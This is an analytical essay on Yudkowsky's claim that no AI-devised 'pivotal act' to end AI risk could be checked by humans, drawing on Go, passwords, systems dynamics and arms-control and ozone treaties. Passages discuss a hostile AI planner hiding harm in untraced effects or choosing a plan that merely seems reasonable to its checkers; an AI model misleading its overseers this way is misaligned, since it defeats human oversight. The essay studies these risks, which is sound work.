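# Whether world-altering leverage requires complex plans beyond human comprehension

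## The claim that a plan strong enough to end AI risk cannot be checked by humans

Several companies are trying to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend, a problem researchers call *alignment*, and some researchers expect a badly aligned superintelligence to kill or disempower humanity. One careful developer cannot remove that danger alone, because a careless one may build a lethal system a year later. People worried about this have therefore looked for a way to stop everyone from building such a system, and some have concluded that only an AI could devise one.

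If an AI wrote the plan, humans would have to judge whether it would work and whether it would be safe before anyone carried it out. According to a well-known argument, humans could not check any plan strong enough to end the danger from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its standard form in June 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) If the argument is right, reading an AI's plan closely before acting on it gives no protection.

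### The acute risk period and the pivotal act

The *acute risk period* is the time during which some developer could build an AI that destroys or disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI (2017) used the phrase in a fundraising post that reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. MIRI argued that nobody can yet say with much confidence what such a future looks like, and that people who had to decide in a hurry would make catastrophic mistakes. They would first need a period of stability, which cannot begin while the next AI project might end in disaster. MIRI expected that ending the acute risk period would require a new technology, and it thought the most likely way to get one in time was to have early AGI systems carry out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. A footnote allowed for other routes, which MIRI considered less likely. Yudkowsky's examples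 in *AGI Ruin* (2022) were also engineering projects.

Yudkowsky had reasons for thinking that the period would not end by itself. Developers train AI on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are in data centres and homes all over the world, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker developers can later do what only the leading one can do today. He asserts, without deriving the figure, that five more actors will reach that point within two years. In his view, if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software both stopped worldwide. He also thinks it would not help to build an AI too weak to do harm. He compares such an AI to a sponge, which is safe but cannot stop another lab from building a dangerous AI.

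Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term *pivotal act* for a single action strong enough to end the acute risk period. Point 6 of *AGI Ruin* argues that somebody must use an AGI to perform one while only a few actors have AGI. His usual example is to burn all the GPUs in the world, using nanomachines (machines on the scale of molecules) that hunt down the chips wherever they are. He writes that he would not want to use a powerful AGI this way, because the nanomachines would have to work in a very complicated open environment, which would make the task needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, and calls it "a mild overestimate." He is open about having also chosen it for rhetorical reasons. He thinks every act that would suffice lies outside what politics currently treats as discussable, so he picked one that he can disown as soon as somebody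 objects to it.

Some critics accept the goal but reject the word "act". Andrew Critch, an AI risk researcher, argued in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that many institutions could bring about the same outcome piece by piece. His example is a far more secure internet, together with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any hardware that appears to be running a rogue AI. States and companies would each design or install a part. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that things sound less frightening when people leave them vague, and asked who would run the pulse emitters and what would happen to countries that refused monitoring. The two disagree about who should act but agree that the outcome takes a lot of power, and Critch quotes *AGI Ruin* with approval on this point. A later version of the list on MIRI's site uses the phrase "pivotal use" of AI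 in points 6 and 7, but the points about checking are unchanged.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks checking fails

In point 7, Yudkowsky says that there is no such thing as a "pivotal weak act". He means a task that is powerful enough to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, that can be done by an AI too weak to be dangerous however badly aligned it is, and that humans cannot simply do now. He says people cannot stop the other developers today because those developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would try. People who want to stop them therefore turn to a system that can do what people could not work out how to do themselves, and such a system is not weak. By contrast, he says, setting a language model loose on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments would be "cool" but would not stop the next lab from carrying on.

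Points 28 to 30 come in a part of the list about seeing what goes on inside an AI. In point 28, Yudkowsky argues that an AI smarter than people in the domain where they use it will consider options they never thought of when it searches for a plan, and that they cannot foresee them all. In point 29, he argues that people cannot tell whether any output of the AI, such as a set of instructions or a DNA sequence to send to a laboratory, will have good consequences just by inspecting it, because those consequences occur in a huge world that people only partly understand.

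Point 30 connects this to the pivotal act. Yudkowsky argues that any such act that people cannot already perform will rely on things the AI has worked out and they have not. At the least, these include the fact that a certain sequence of actions leads to the world they want. People will then not know enough to work out all the results of that sequence. He adds that an AI whose actions you can fully foresee in some domain is much weaker than humans there, since you could not foresee so much even of a person as clever as yourself who was trying to fool you. He concludes that no output of an AGI is both checkable by humans and enough to save the world once checked.

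Checking a plan in advance matters so much because of what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a bad enough failure with an AI capable of killing everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. He thinks that people with a century and unlimited retries would solve the problem. He also sets a low bar for success, since he would accept a powerful AGI that performs its great task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. That suggests that "checkable" in point 30 should not mean "provably safe". However, the wording of the point suggests a stricter standard, because it refers to understanding *all* the effects of an action, and nobody understands all the effects of anything they do.

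### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Ending the acute risk period takes great power, because something must stop every other developer from building a lethal AI.
2. Nothing that humans can already do is enough.
3. So a sufficient plan must use facts about the world that humans lack.
4. So humans cannot trace the plan's effects.
5. So humans cannot check the plan.

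A plan is *legible* if an informed person can follow how it works, from the action to the intended result. It is *opaque* if informed people cannot follow how it works even when someone shows them. The argument starts from how much a plan must achieve and concludes that the plan is opaque.

Steps 1 and 2 are premises about the world. The remaining steps are meant to follow from them, but each inference needs a further assumption. For example, "humans cannot do it" does not by itself imply "humans lack the facts", because people may also fail for lack of money or authority, or because someone whose consent they need refuses. Yudkowsky himself says that nobody can stop the other developers today because those developers resist and are equally strong. He gets from this opposition to missing knowledge by supposing that overcoming it requires something cleverer than anyone has thought of.

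Whether missing facts make a plan's effects untraceable depends on what kind of fact is missing. On a thin reading, people simply had not thought of this sequence of actions, which is true of every new idea, including ones that seem obvious a minute later. On a thick reading, the plan works through a mechanism people do not know about, as an air conditioner would have for anyone in the thirteenth century. In point 30, Yudkowsky asserts only the thin version ("at the least"), while step 4 seems to need the thick one. His preamble contains an example of the thin kind. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated function, the sigmoid, to pass signals from layer to layer, until researchers found that keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero was far simpler and worked much better. Once they had found this rule, anybody could understand it. Yudkowsky tells the story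 to show how badly things go without such ideas, and he says that a textbook full of them from a hundred years in the future would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The example is a favorable one, though, because researchers could try the simpler rule as often as they liked and nobody was trying to deceive them.

People can often judge that a plan would work without knowing everything it would bring about, as governments do when they pass budgets. Untraceable effects therefore don't by themselves make a plan impossible to check. But if the *planner*, the person or AI that proposes the plan, is hostile, the harm would be in the effects that nobody traced. Yudkowsky's comparison is with a clever person who is trying to fool you. That person is your equal, so the comparison doesn't depend on the planner being superhuman or the plan being especially powerful.

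Other alignment researchers disagree about the argument at roughly these points. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of that company's team rated each point on the list. Point 28, that a powerful AI searches options people cannot foresee, was among those they agreed with most, and point 6 was among those they rejected most. They thought it necessary to end the acute risk period, but not through one sudden move by a small group. They were divided on points 7 and 30. One comment against point 30 was that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, says the same of research and development in virtually every domain in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky. The sample is small, and some of the eight worked from one-line summaries. This matters for point 30 in particular,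 because its summary, that no output humans can check is powerful enough to save the world, left out a condition in Yudkowsky's sentence.

### The qualification in point 30

Point 30 covers any pivotal act "that is not something we can go do right now". Yudkowsky relies on point 7 to establish that there are no pivotal acts people could perform today, and he does not argue in point 30 that such acts would be hard to check.

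Whether point 30 covers a plan may then depend on what "can" means. Suppose that governments could end the acute risk period by signing and enforcing a treaty, and that lawyers could draft it this month, but the governments do not want it. In one sense people can do this now, since they have the means and the knowledge and lack only the will, so point 30 does not cover the treaty. In another sense they cannot, because an attempt made tomorrow would fail. Point 30 then covers the treaty, but Yudkowsky's reason for opacity does not apply, since people already know how the treaty would work. An AI might still contribute a way of getting the governments to sign. That would be a second plan, and it could be opaque even if people fully understood the treaty.

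So the argument applies to plans that need an AI's insight. It leaves open plans that people understand but have not carried out, and such plans exist. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It recommends a course in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. MIRI (2024) itself now aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and Yudkowsky has also called for this kind of international halt. Whether either plan would work is disputed, but readers can follow how each is supposed to work.

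A further claim often travels with the argument, that whatever humans are able to check they could already have done without the AI.

### Where four kinds of leverage meet the argument

*Leverage* is the size of an act's effect on the world relative to the effort and resources it takes. People have gained it in several ways, and these cast doubt on different steps of the argument.

The possibility of an agreement between states challenges step 2, the premise that nothing humans can already do is enough. States have long experience of binding one another by rules. If a rule against building certain systems would end the acute risk period, only consent is missing. Yudkowsky already answers this in his list, where he says that the other developers do not want to stop and that chips and algorithms would keep improving under any agreement that failed to halt both. Christiano grants that such coordination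 has often failed even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was weaker. But he thinks it takes extreme confidence about how governments behave to prefer an overwhelming technical advantage to ordinary political influence. The eight at DeepMind listed among their main points of division whether cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work.

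Control of a *chokepoint*, meaning a supplier, place or component that many depend on and cannot quickly replace, also challenges step 2 and bears on step 1. Yudkowsky reasons that affecting every developer in the world takes great power. At a chokepoint, a modest act can have that effect because the industry already depends on that one part. His remark that GPUs are everywhere counts against this for the chips people already own, but it leaves open how many firms can make the next generation.

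A *deterrent threat* is a promise to penalize an action, made to prevent that action. Such threats challenge the reason Yudkowsky gives for step 2, which is that people cannot stop rival developers because the rivals are roughly their equals. Deterrence does not require superior strength, because when it works, it makes the opponent prefer to hold back.

The argument was made about new engineering, such as the nanomachines that burn GPUs. Someone who expects humans to be able to check a new technology can accept steps 1 and 2, and also step 3, since an unprecedented device may well rest on facts that nobody knew before. They could reject step 4 because people might come to understand those facts once the AI had explained them, and could then trace the device's effects. Or they could accept step 4 but reject step 5, because people might learn enough from testing the device even if they never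 understood it.

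## Power, complexity and comprehensibility are different properties

Asking whether humans can understand a plan combines at least four questions: whether they can follow its instructions, explain why it works, foresee its effects, and check it. Aspirin shows that the answers can differ. Swallowing a tablet for a headache is simple, but doctors recommended aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane found in 1971 that it works by stopping the body from making certain substances involved in pain and fever. Nobody foresaw that it could bring on a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from a virus. Yet throughout that time, chemists could distinguish a pure tablet from a contaminated one, and researchers could run a trial to distinguish aspirin's effects from those of chalk.

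Whether an action is short to state, whether anyone knows why it works, whether anyone can foresee its side effects, and whether a checker can tell a good version from a bad one are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Before anyone acts on an AI's plan, what matters is whether people would catch a bad one, and a plan's length is a poor guide to that. The word "complex" can obscure this when people say that a plan strong enough to end the acute risk period would be too complex for humans, because it suggests a plan that is long to state.

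### Description length and logical depth

Computer scientists measure how long a thing takes to describe separately from how much work it takes to produce. Its *Kolmogorov complexity*, or description length, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million zeros have a very short description because one line of code can print them. A million coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. This is because there are 2^n strings of n zeros and ones, but fewer than 2^(n−9) programs that are at least ten binary digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 can have such a program.

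Most strings that need a long description are noise. For this reason, the physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, treats description length as a measure of randomness, which is highest for sequences with no organization. A plan can also need a long description without being hard to understand. A campaign to vaccinate a whole country needs a list of addresses and appointment times that no program could shorten much, but any clerk can follow every line of the list.

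Bennett's own measure, *logical depth*, is roughly the time that the shortest program, or one nearly as short, needs to run. His exact definition imagines a computer running programs typed at random. A string is t steps deep, with b bits of confidence, if programs that finish within t steps account for less than 1/2^b of the total chance of producing it. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because the only way to produce them is to copy them out, and copying is fast. The second million digits of pi look like coin tosses, but a short program produces them after working through the first million, so they may well be deep. (Nobody has proved it.)

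Bennett proves that deep strings exist by giving a short procedure for producing one. The procedure simulates every computation below a certain enormous length, then prints the first string that those computations are very unlikely to produce. A short description can therefore specify exactly one string that nobody will ever find by following it, because doing so would take more time and memory than any physical computer could have.

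Neither measure is computable. Anyone can show that a string has a short description by writing a short program that produces it, but there is no general method for showing that no such program exists. A string that looks like noise may be the output of a small program that runs for a very long time. So a reader who sees no pattern in a plan has not shown that there is none, and a plan that is opaque now might become understandable once somebody finds a better way to describe it.

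### A Go move, an airliner and a password

The board game Go is close to a textbook case of depth. Its rules fit on a page, and so would a program that finds perfect play by trying every sequence of moves. But Dean (2026) calculates in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that a game of around 150 moves, with around 250 choices at each, gives a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. AlphaGo, the program with which Google's AI company DeepMind beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, searched only a tiny part of that tree. It used neural networks, trained on 30 million human moves and tens of millions of games of self-play, to choose which moves to consider and to estimate how promising a position was. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone. One of DeepMind's engineers called AlphaGo "a very, very simple program", and Dean basically agrees, though making it strong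 took an enormous amount of computing.

AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, a single stone on the fifth line from the edge. It was a "shoulder hit", which presses diagonally on an opponent's stone, and players thought a shoulder hit so far from the edge conceded too much territory. Commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it, and Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply.

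Move 37 can be stated very briefly, since the board has only 361 points. A single move is too short to be deep in Bennett's sense, because a program can print it directly, though a long list of the best moves in thousands of positions might be deep. People often quote odds of 1 in 10,000 that a human would have played move 37. Dean traces the figure to the network that DeepMind had trained to imitate strong players, so it measures how unusual the move was, not how hard it was to understand. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won.

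Players worked out the purpose of AlphaGo's shoulder hit within hours. On the day of the game, *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (Kierulf, 2016) explained that AlphaGo had earlier played a threat that professionals usually save for later, and that the shoulder hit made those stones work together. AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. KataGo, a separate program, chose the same move after one preliminary exchange when it analysed the game for AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019).

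Other surprising AlphaGo moves were also understandable once explained. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes the program's habit of invading a corner very early in the game. Textbooks advised against this because the standard sequence of moves gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out the last few exchanges of that sequence, kept the territory and conceded much less influence. A club player can see the reason once somebody points out the missing exchanges. This is DeepMind's own account of its program, but professionals were soon playing AlphaGo's new lines in official games, and one of them won using such a line.

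These explanations tell a player what the stone achieved, but they don't prove that it was the best move. Proving that requires searching through the replies, which is the same work as finding the move. Understanding a move afterwards is also much easier than predicting the next one. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone head start. He spends more than ten hours a day with Go programs, and his moves match their suggestions 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5%, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report on the first game in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Yet he said that the third move of that game took him completely by surprise and undid his preparation, and he lost. He then won the next two games and the series, according to 권's report from Seoul, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026). How much players in general have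 learned from Go programs is disputed. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023) found that experts play better than they did before such programs, but in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), the competitive player TuesdayBornWhale reads the same data as showing hardly any effect.

A password is also short and decisive, but it is hard to find for a different reason. A Go player has all the relevant facts in the rules and lacks only the time to work out what follows from them, whereas someone guessing a password lacks a fact that can't be worked out by thinking about the lock. Twelve characters drawn at random from the 94 on a keyboard allow about 5 × 10^23 combinations, and a machine making a trillion guesses a second would need some 15,000 years to try them all. Yet anyone can check a proposed password by typing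 it in.

This bears on the step in Yudkowsky's argument from "humans cannot do it" to "humans lack the facts". The missing facts may be consequences of things people already know, as in Go, or new information, as with the password. Either kind can be easy or hard to check. Paul Christiano's view that checking an answer is easier than producing it is plainly true of a password, but fails for the claim that a Go move is the best one on the board. It may still hold for the weaker claim that the move is good enough to win, since strong players or programs can play the position out many times. Both examples are also safe to check, because a wrong password or a lost game does no harm. But typing in a password only tests whether it opens the door, not what is behind it.

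A full description of an airliner would be very long, but its outline is easy to follow. An airliner has millions of parts, and no single person understands them all. An aeronautical engineer can still understand how it flies in terms of its engines, wings and control surfaces, and leave the inner workings of each to colleagues. Wing designers need to know the engine's weight and thrust, but not how its turbine blades are made.

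Manufacturers don't rely on this understanding alone. Jay Forrester observes in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971) that no company would put a new airplane into production without laboratory tests, which expose many weaknesses before they cause disasters, though they don't guarantee against failure. Engineers also learned much of what they know about safe aircraft by investigating crashes, a way of learning that Yudkowsky's first critical try rules out.

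### Whose comprehension counts

Airliners are already beyond "human comprehension" if that means one person holding every detail in mind, yet people board them without much worry. Yudkowsky writes about what humans can check, and his reasoning doesn't assume a single checker. A more demanding test of his claim allows an institution to do the checking, with specialists each responsible for a part.

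Institutional understanding can miss properties that a whole has but none of its parts has. Bennett gives a mathematical example that combines a deep string, digit by digit, with an equally long string of coin tosses, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree. The result also looks like coin tosses. If one department inspected only the tosses and another only the result, both could honestly report finding nothing but noise, yet anyone with both strings could immediately recover the deep string.

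Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics, found something similar in companies. System dynamics models organizations, cities and economies as networks of feedback loops. The people he interviewed in troubled firms described their own surroundings fairly correctly and gave sensible reasons for what they did. But when he put their stated policies into a computer model, he often found that the policies together were enough to cause the trouble everyone was trying to fix. An airliner is easier to understand because its designers work hard to keep the parts from affecting one another except in specified ways. Nobody designed a city or an economy that way, and a plan that acts on the whole world would have to work among such systems.

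People can also use tools. Forrester thought that the human mind is good at describing how the parts of a system work but bad at deducing what they will do together, which computers do well. He thought a model lets people check conclusions they could never reach unaided, although it is only as good as the expertise behind it. Proof checkers, which now confirm mathematical proofs found by AI, require less judgment. In each case, people don't follow every step themselves and instead rely on the tool and what they put into it.

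So the tool that checks a plan has to be independent of the planner. KataGo's agreement with AlphaGo about move 37 is some evidence because DeepMind did not build KataGo, but it is limited evidence because KataGo learned Go in much the same way and may share AlphaGo's blind spots. If the only tool able to check a plan were another AI as powerful as the planner and no better understood, people would need a reason to trust that AI, just as they did with the planner. Ordinary simulations and proof checkers do not raise this problem in the same form, because people can inspect and test them beforehand.

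### Leverage points that people push the wrong way

The systems researcher Donella Meadows, who trained under Forrester at MIT, popularized the idea that complex systems have *leverage points*. *Places to Intervene in a System* (Meadows, 1997) defines these as places where "a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything." It retells one of Forrester's favorite stories, that in company after company people know intuitively where the leverage point is, but "everyone is pushing it in the wrong direction!" If that is right, powerful actions are often simple, and people miss them because the right move looks like a mistake.

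Forrester's best-known example is low-cost housing. In the late 1960s he worked with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, on a computer model of how a city grows and decays. They used it to examine four common programs for poor city centers: jobs for the unemployed, training, federal subsidies and low-cost housing. In the model, all four ranged from useless to harmful, even for the poor. Forrester's explanation for housing takes only a few steps. As buildings age, businesses leave and poorer people move into the old homes at higher densities, so there are soon more residents than jobs. New low-cost housing attracts still more people who need work and takes up land that employers could have used. Incomes fall further, and the city responds by building more low-cost housing.

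A reader can follow Forrester's argument without a computer, and can just as easily follow the opposite argument, that poor people are better off if they can afford somewhere to live. Choosing between them takes more than understanding them, because the answer depends on how readily people move to a city for its housing and how many jobs the land would otherwise support. Forrester assumes that people keep moving until most places are about equally attractive, and a reader who thinks people are more rooted than that has reason to doubt the result.

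The evidence for the general claim about leverage points is fairly weak. Forrester drew his story from firms with severe, well-known difficulties, where we would expect people to push a lever the wrong way more often than in other firms. He was also looking for simple interventions, so the story can't show how many strong ones are complicated. It does make it plausible that some powerful actions are short, use no unknown mechanism and still go unnoticed for decades.

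Forrester thought the usual obstacle was "not shortage of data but rather inability to perceive the consequences" of what people already know. That is encouraging for finding plans, because an AI that traced those consequences better than people do might find a simple plan and explain it in a way they could follow, much as AlphaGo's early corner invasion made sense to professionals once they had seen it. People's failure to think of a plan would then be only weak evidence that they couldn't understand it.

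Powerful interventions may be hard to check even when they are easy to understand. If people's intuitions about which interventions are good are often wrong, a plan that seems reasonable to a reader may not be, and a planner that wanted to mislead could choose the version that feels natural. An intervention that pushes in the wrong direction could also do as much harm as people hoped it would do good. Checkers would need evidence about how strong each effect is, such as from models or small trials, as well as a plausible explanation of each step.

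Agreements, chokepoints, deterrent threats and new engineering differ in where their power comes from, what a person or an institution with good tools would have to understand to judge them, and what makes them difficult. An act can be hard to think of, hard to get others to accept, hard to carry out or hard to check.

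## Agreements: how a simple rule changes what many actors do

An agreement between states is usually easy to think of but hard to get others to accept. Its main rule may fit in a sentence, such as "nobody makes this chemical after 1996". A state that follows the rule alone achieves little and may lose business to its neighbors, but it may be glad to follow the rule if they do too. The agreement works by changing what each government expects the others to do. Its effect comes from the parties, who could have stopped making the chemical at any time, and depends very little on how ingenious the plan is.

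### The tipping point

A simple model shows how a country's decision to join a treaty can depend on how many others it expects to join. Suppose joining costs a country an amount c, for instance because its factories must switch to a more expensive chemical. Members refuse to trade certain goods with outsiders, so staying out also has a cost, which rises with the number of members. If k is the share of countries that have joined, staying out costs t × k, where t is what a country would lose if all the others were members. Joining is therefore cheaper than staying out once k is greater than c/t.

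With c = 2 and t = 5, the tipping point is 2/5, or 40%.

| Share that has joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1 | Stay out |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | No difference |
| 60% | 2 | 3 | Join |
| 100% | 2 | 5 | Join |

If 30% of countries have joined, staying out costs 1.5, and each member would save 0.5 by leaving. As members leave, the cost of staying out falls, so more leave until the treaty collapses. If 50% have joined, staying out costs 2.5, and outsiders gain by joining. Each new member raises the cost of staying out, so more join until every country is a member.

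Both outcomes are stable, although countries may much prefer one of them. If each country gains 4 when everyone gives up the chemical and loses 2 by giving it up itself, full membership leaves each 2 better off than no treaty. But no country will go first, because it would lose 2 and change almost nothing. The same governments, with the same interests and the same treaty text, can end up with either outcome depending on what they expect of one another.

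Treaty designers can make the good outcome easier to reach. If richer members pay half the cost of joining, c falls to 1 and the tipping point to 20%. Doubling the penalty instead would also lower the tipping point to 20%. Designers can also have the treaty take effect only once enough countries have ratified it, so that no country risks paying alone. But if t is smaller than c, there is no tipping point, because staying out is cheaper even for the last country left outside.

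The model leaves out a good deal, including differences in countries' size and in what they stand to lose. Because of these differences, the share that matters is often a share of the market rather than of the number of countries. The model also assumes that members will impose the penalty, although a trade ban also hurts the country that imposes it.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are stable and cheap gases, in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits off chlorine atoms that destroy ozone. The ozone there shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, and in September 1987 governments adopted the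 Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs.

The protocol's original schedule required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Developing countries got ten more years. The limits apply to both production and consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't meet its target by closing a factory and buying the same gas abroad. The protocol could not take effect until at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

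A second rule banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. A country outside the treaty could keep making CFCs but would lose most of its foreign customers as membership grew.

China and India had large home markets, so losing foreign trade threatened them less, and both stayed out at first. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' costs of complying. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

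The parties also agreed on how to revise the rules. They can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a decision that binds every member, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country ratifies separately. In 1990 they replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. A 2016 amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, CFC substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate.

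### Results so far

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which has 198 parties including the European Union. According to the Ozone Secretariat, 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. If countries keep their present policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

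The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the weakest since the early 1990s, with over a quarter less ozone missing at its worst than the average for 1990 to 2010. A year later, unusually strong winds circling the pole produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole with NASA, still expects recovery later this century and estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

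The rule also has a gap. It exempts CFCs and similar gases that factories use up as raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that continuing emissions from industry are slowing the recovery. Anyone reading the treaty could see the exemption, but judging whether it was harmless required knowing how much chemical plants leak.

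### Why the trade rule mattered

The economist Barrett (2008) says in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that an environmental treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require them to change their behavior substantially, all at the same time. Meeting only one or two of these conditions is easy, since a treaty that requires nothing of its members can have full membership and perfect compliance.

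Barrett thinks the trade ban was the main reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol and kept to it. By his account, members never had to impose the ban because outsiders believed they would. The threat was credible because members had a selfish reason to carry it out. If a non-member could sell CFCs freely, production would move there, and members would lose their industry without saving any ozone. A ban would prevent that, so it would protect members as well as punish outsiders. Making t a fixed number in the tipping model assumes this credibility. Barrett warns that one can't simply raise t, because severe punishments are usually less credible.

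Customs officers also had to be able to apply the ban. The parties first meant to extend it to goods made *using* CFCs, even if none remained in the product, but dropped the idea after experts concluded that it was not feasible.

Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrial countries. It too had a simple rule and a clause delaying its effect until enough countries had ratified. But a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much only had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, and it could cancel that penalty by negotiating a generous limit for that period. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target. In the model's terms, t was close to zero.

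The trade ban's contribution to Montreal's success is hard to establish, since a threat that nobody carries out leaves little evidence of its effect. China and India joined only after the fund existed, which suggests that the ban was not enough for everyone. Barrett grants that conditions were unusually favorable. Ozone loss harms every country, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were the best placed to sell the substitutes. With c that low, a modest penalty had a large effect. Barrett adds that the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

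### How scientists caught new CFC-11 emissions

Countries report their own production to the protocol's secretariat, so a country that breaks the rules can underreport it. The treaty's best-known test involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Reported production was close to zero, so the amount in the air should have kept falling at a steady pace or faster, even though old foam and refrigerators were still leaking the gas.

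In May 2018 the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in Nature that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, the gas had also begun to arrive together with other industrial pollutants. A change in the winds could explain part of the slowdown, but the team estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and thought the source was probably in eastern Asia. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published interviews in which 18 Chinese foam companies said they were using CFC-11.

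Tracing the emissions required measurements closer to the source. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes of the gas when the wind blew from certain directions. Matthew Rigby and colleagues ran weather models backwards from those spikes and in 2019 traced much of the new emissions to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from this region accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the worldwide increase. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and seized stocks, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise.

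This is *verification*, or checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Chemistry made it possible here because CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for about fifty years, so secret production anywhere eventually shows up in air samples worldwide. Detection still took about five years, and it helped that two stations happened to be downwind. Large parts of the world have no station nearby. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed adding stations, chiefly in the global South, but could not agree on the terms for host countries. They also considered a mismatch between reported and measured emissions of another gas, HFC-23, and decided to encourage members to share data voluntarily.

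### A ban without verification: biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has a rule at least as simple as Montreal's. States that join promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. Governments signed it in 1972, and when it took effect in 1975 it became the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. It does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

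The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official depositaries, along with the United States and Britain, yet it began expanding its biological weapons program around the time it signed. Biopreparat, an organization founded in the early 1970s, posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Tens of thousands of people there and in the military's own laboratories worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

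In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that believable. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues disproved it only in 1994, by showing that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons program existed.

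Adding secret cheating to the tipping model shows the weakness. A member that cheats in secret is penalized only if the others find out. If the chance of that is p, the expected penalty is p × t × k. Suppose every country is a member, t is still 5 and p is one in ten. The expected penalty is then 0.5, while cheating saves 2, so a country gains by cheating even if all the others comply. The convention also did little to change what Soviet officials expected of their rivals. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed it.

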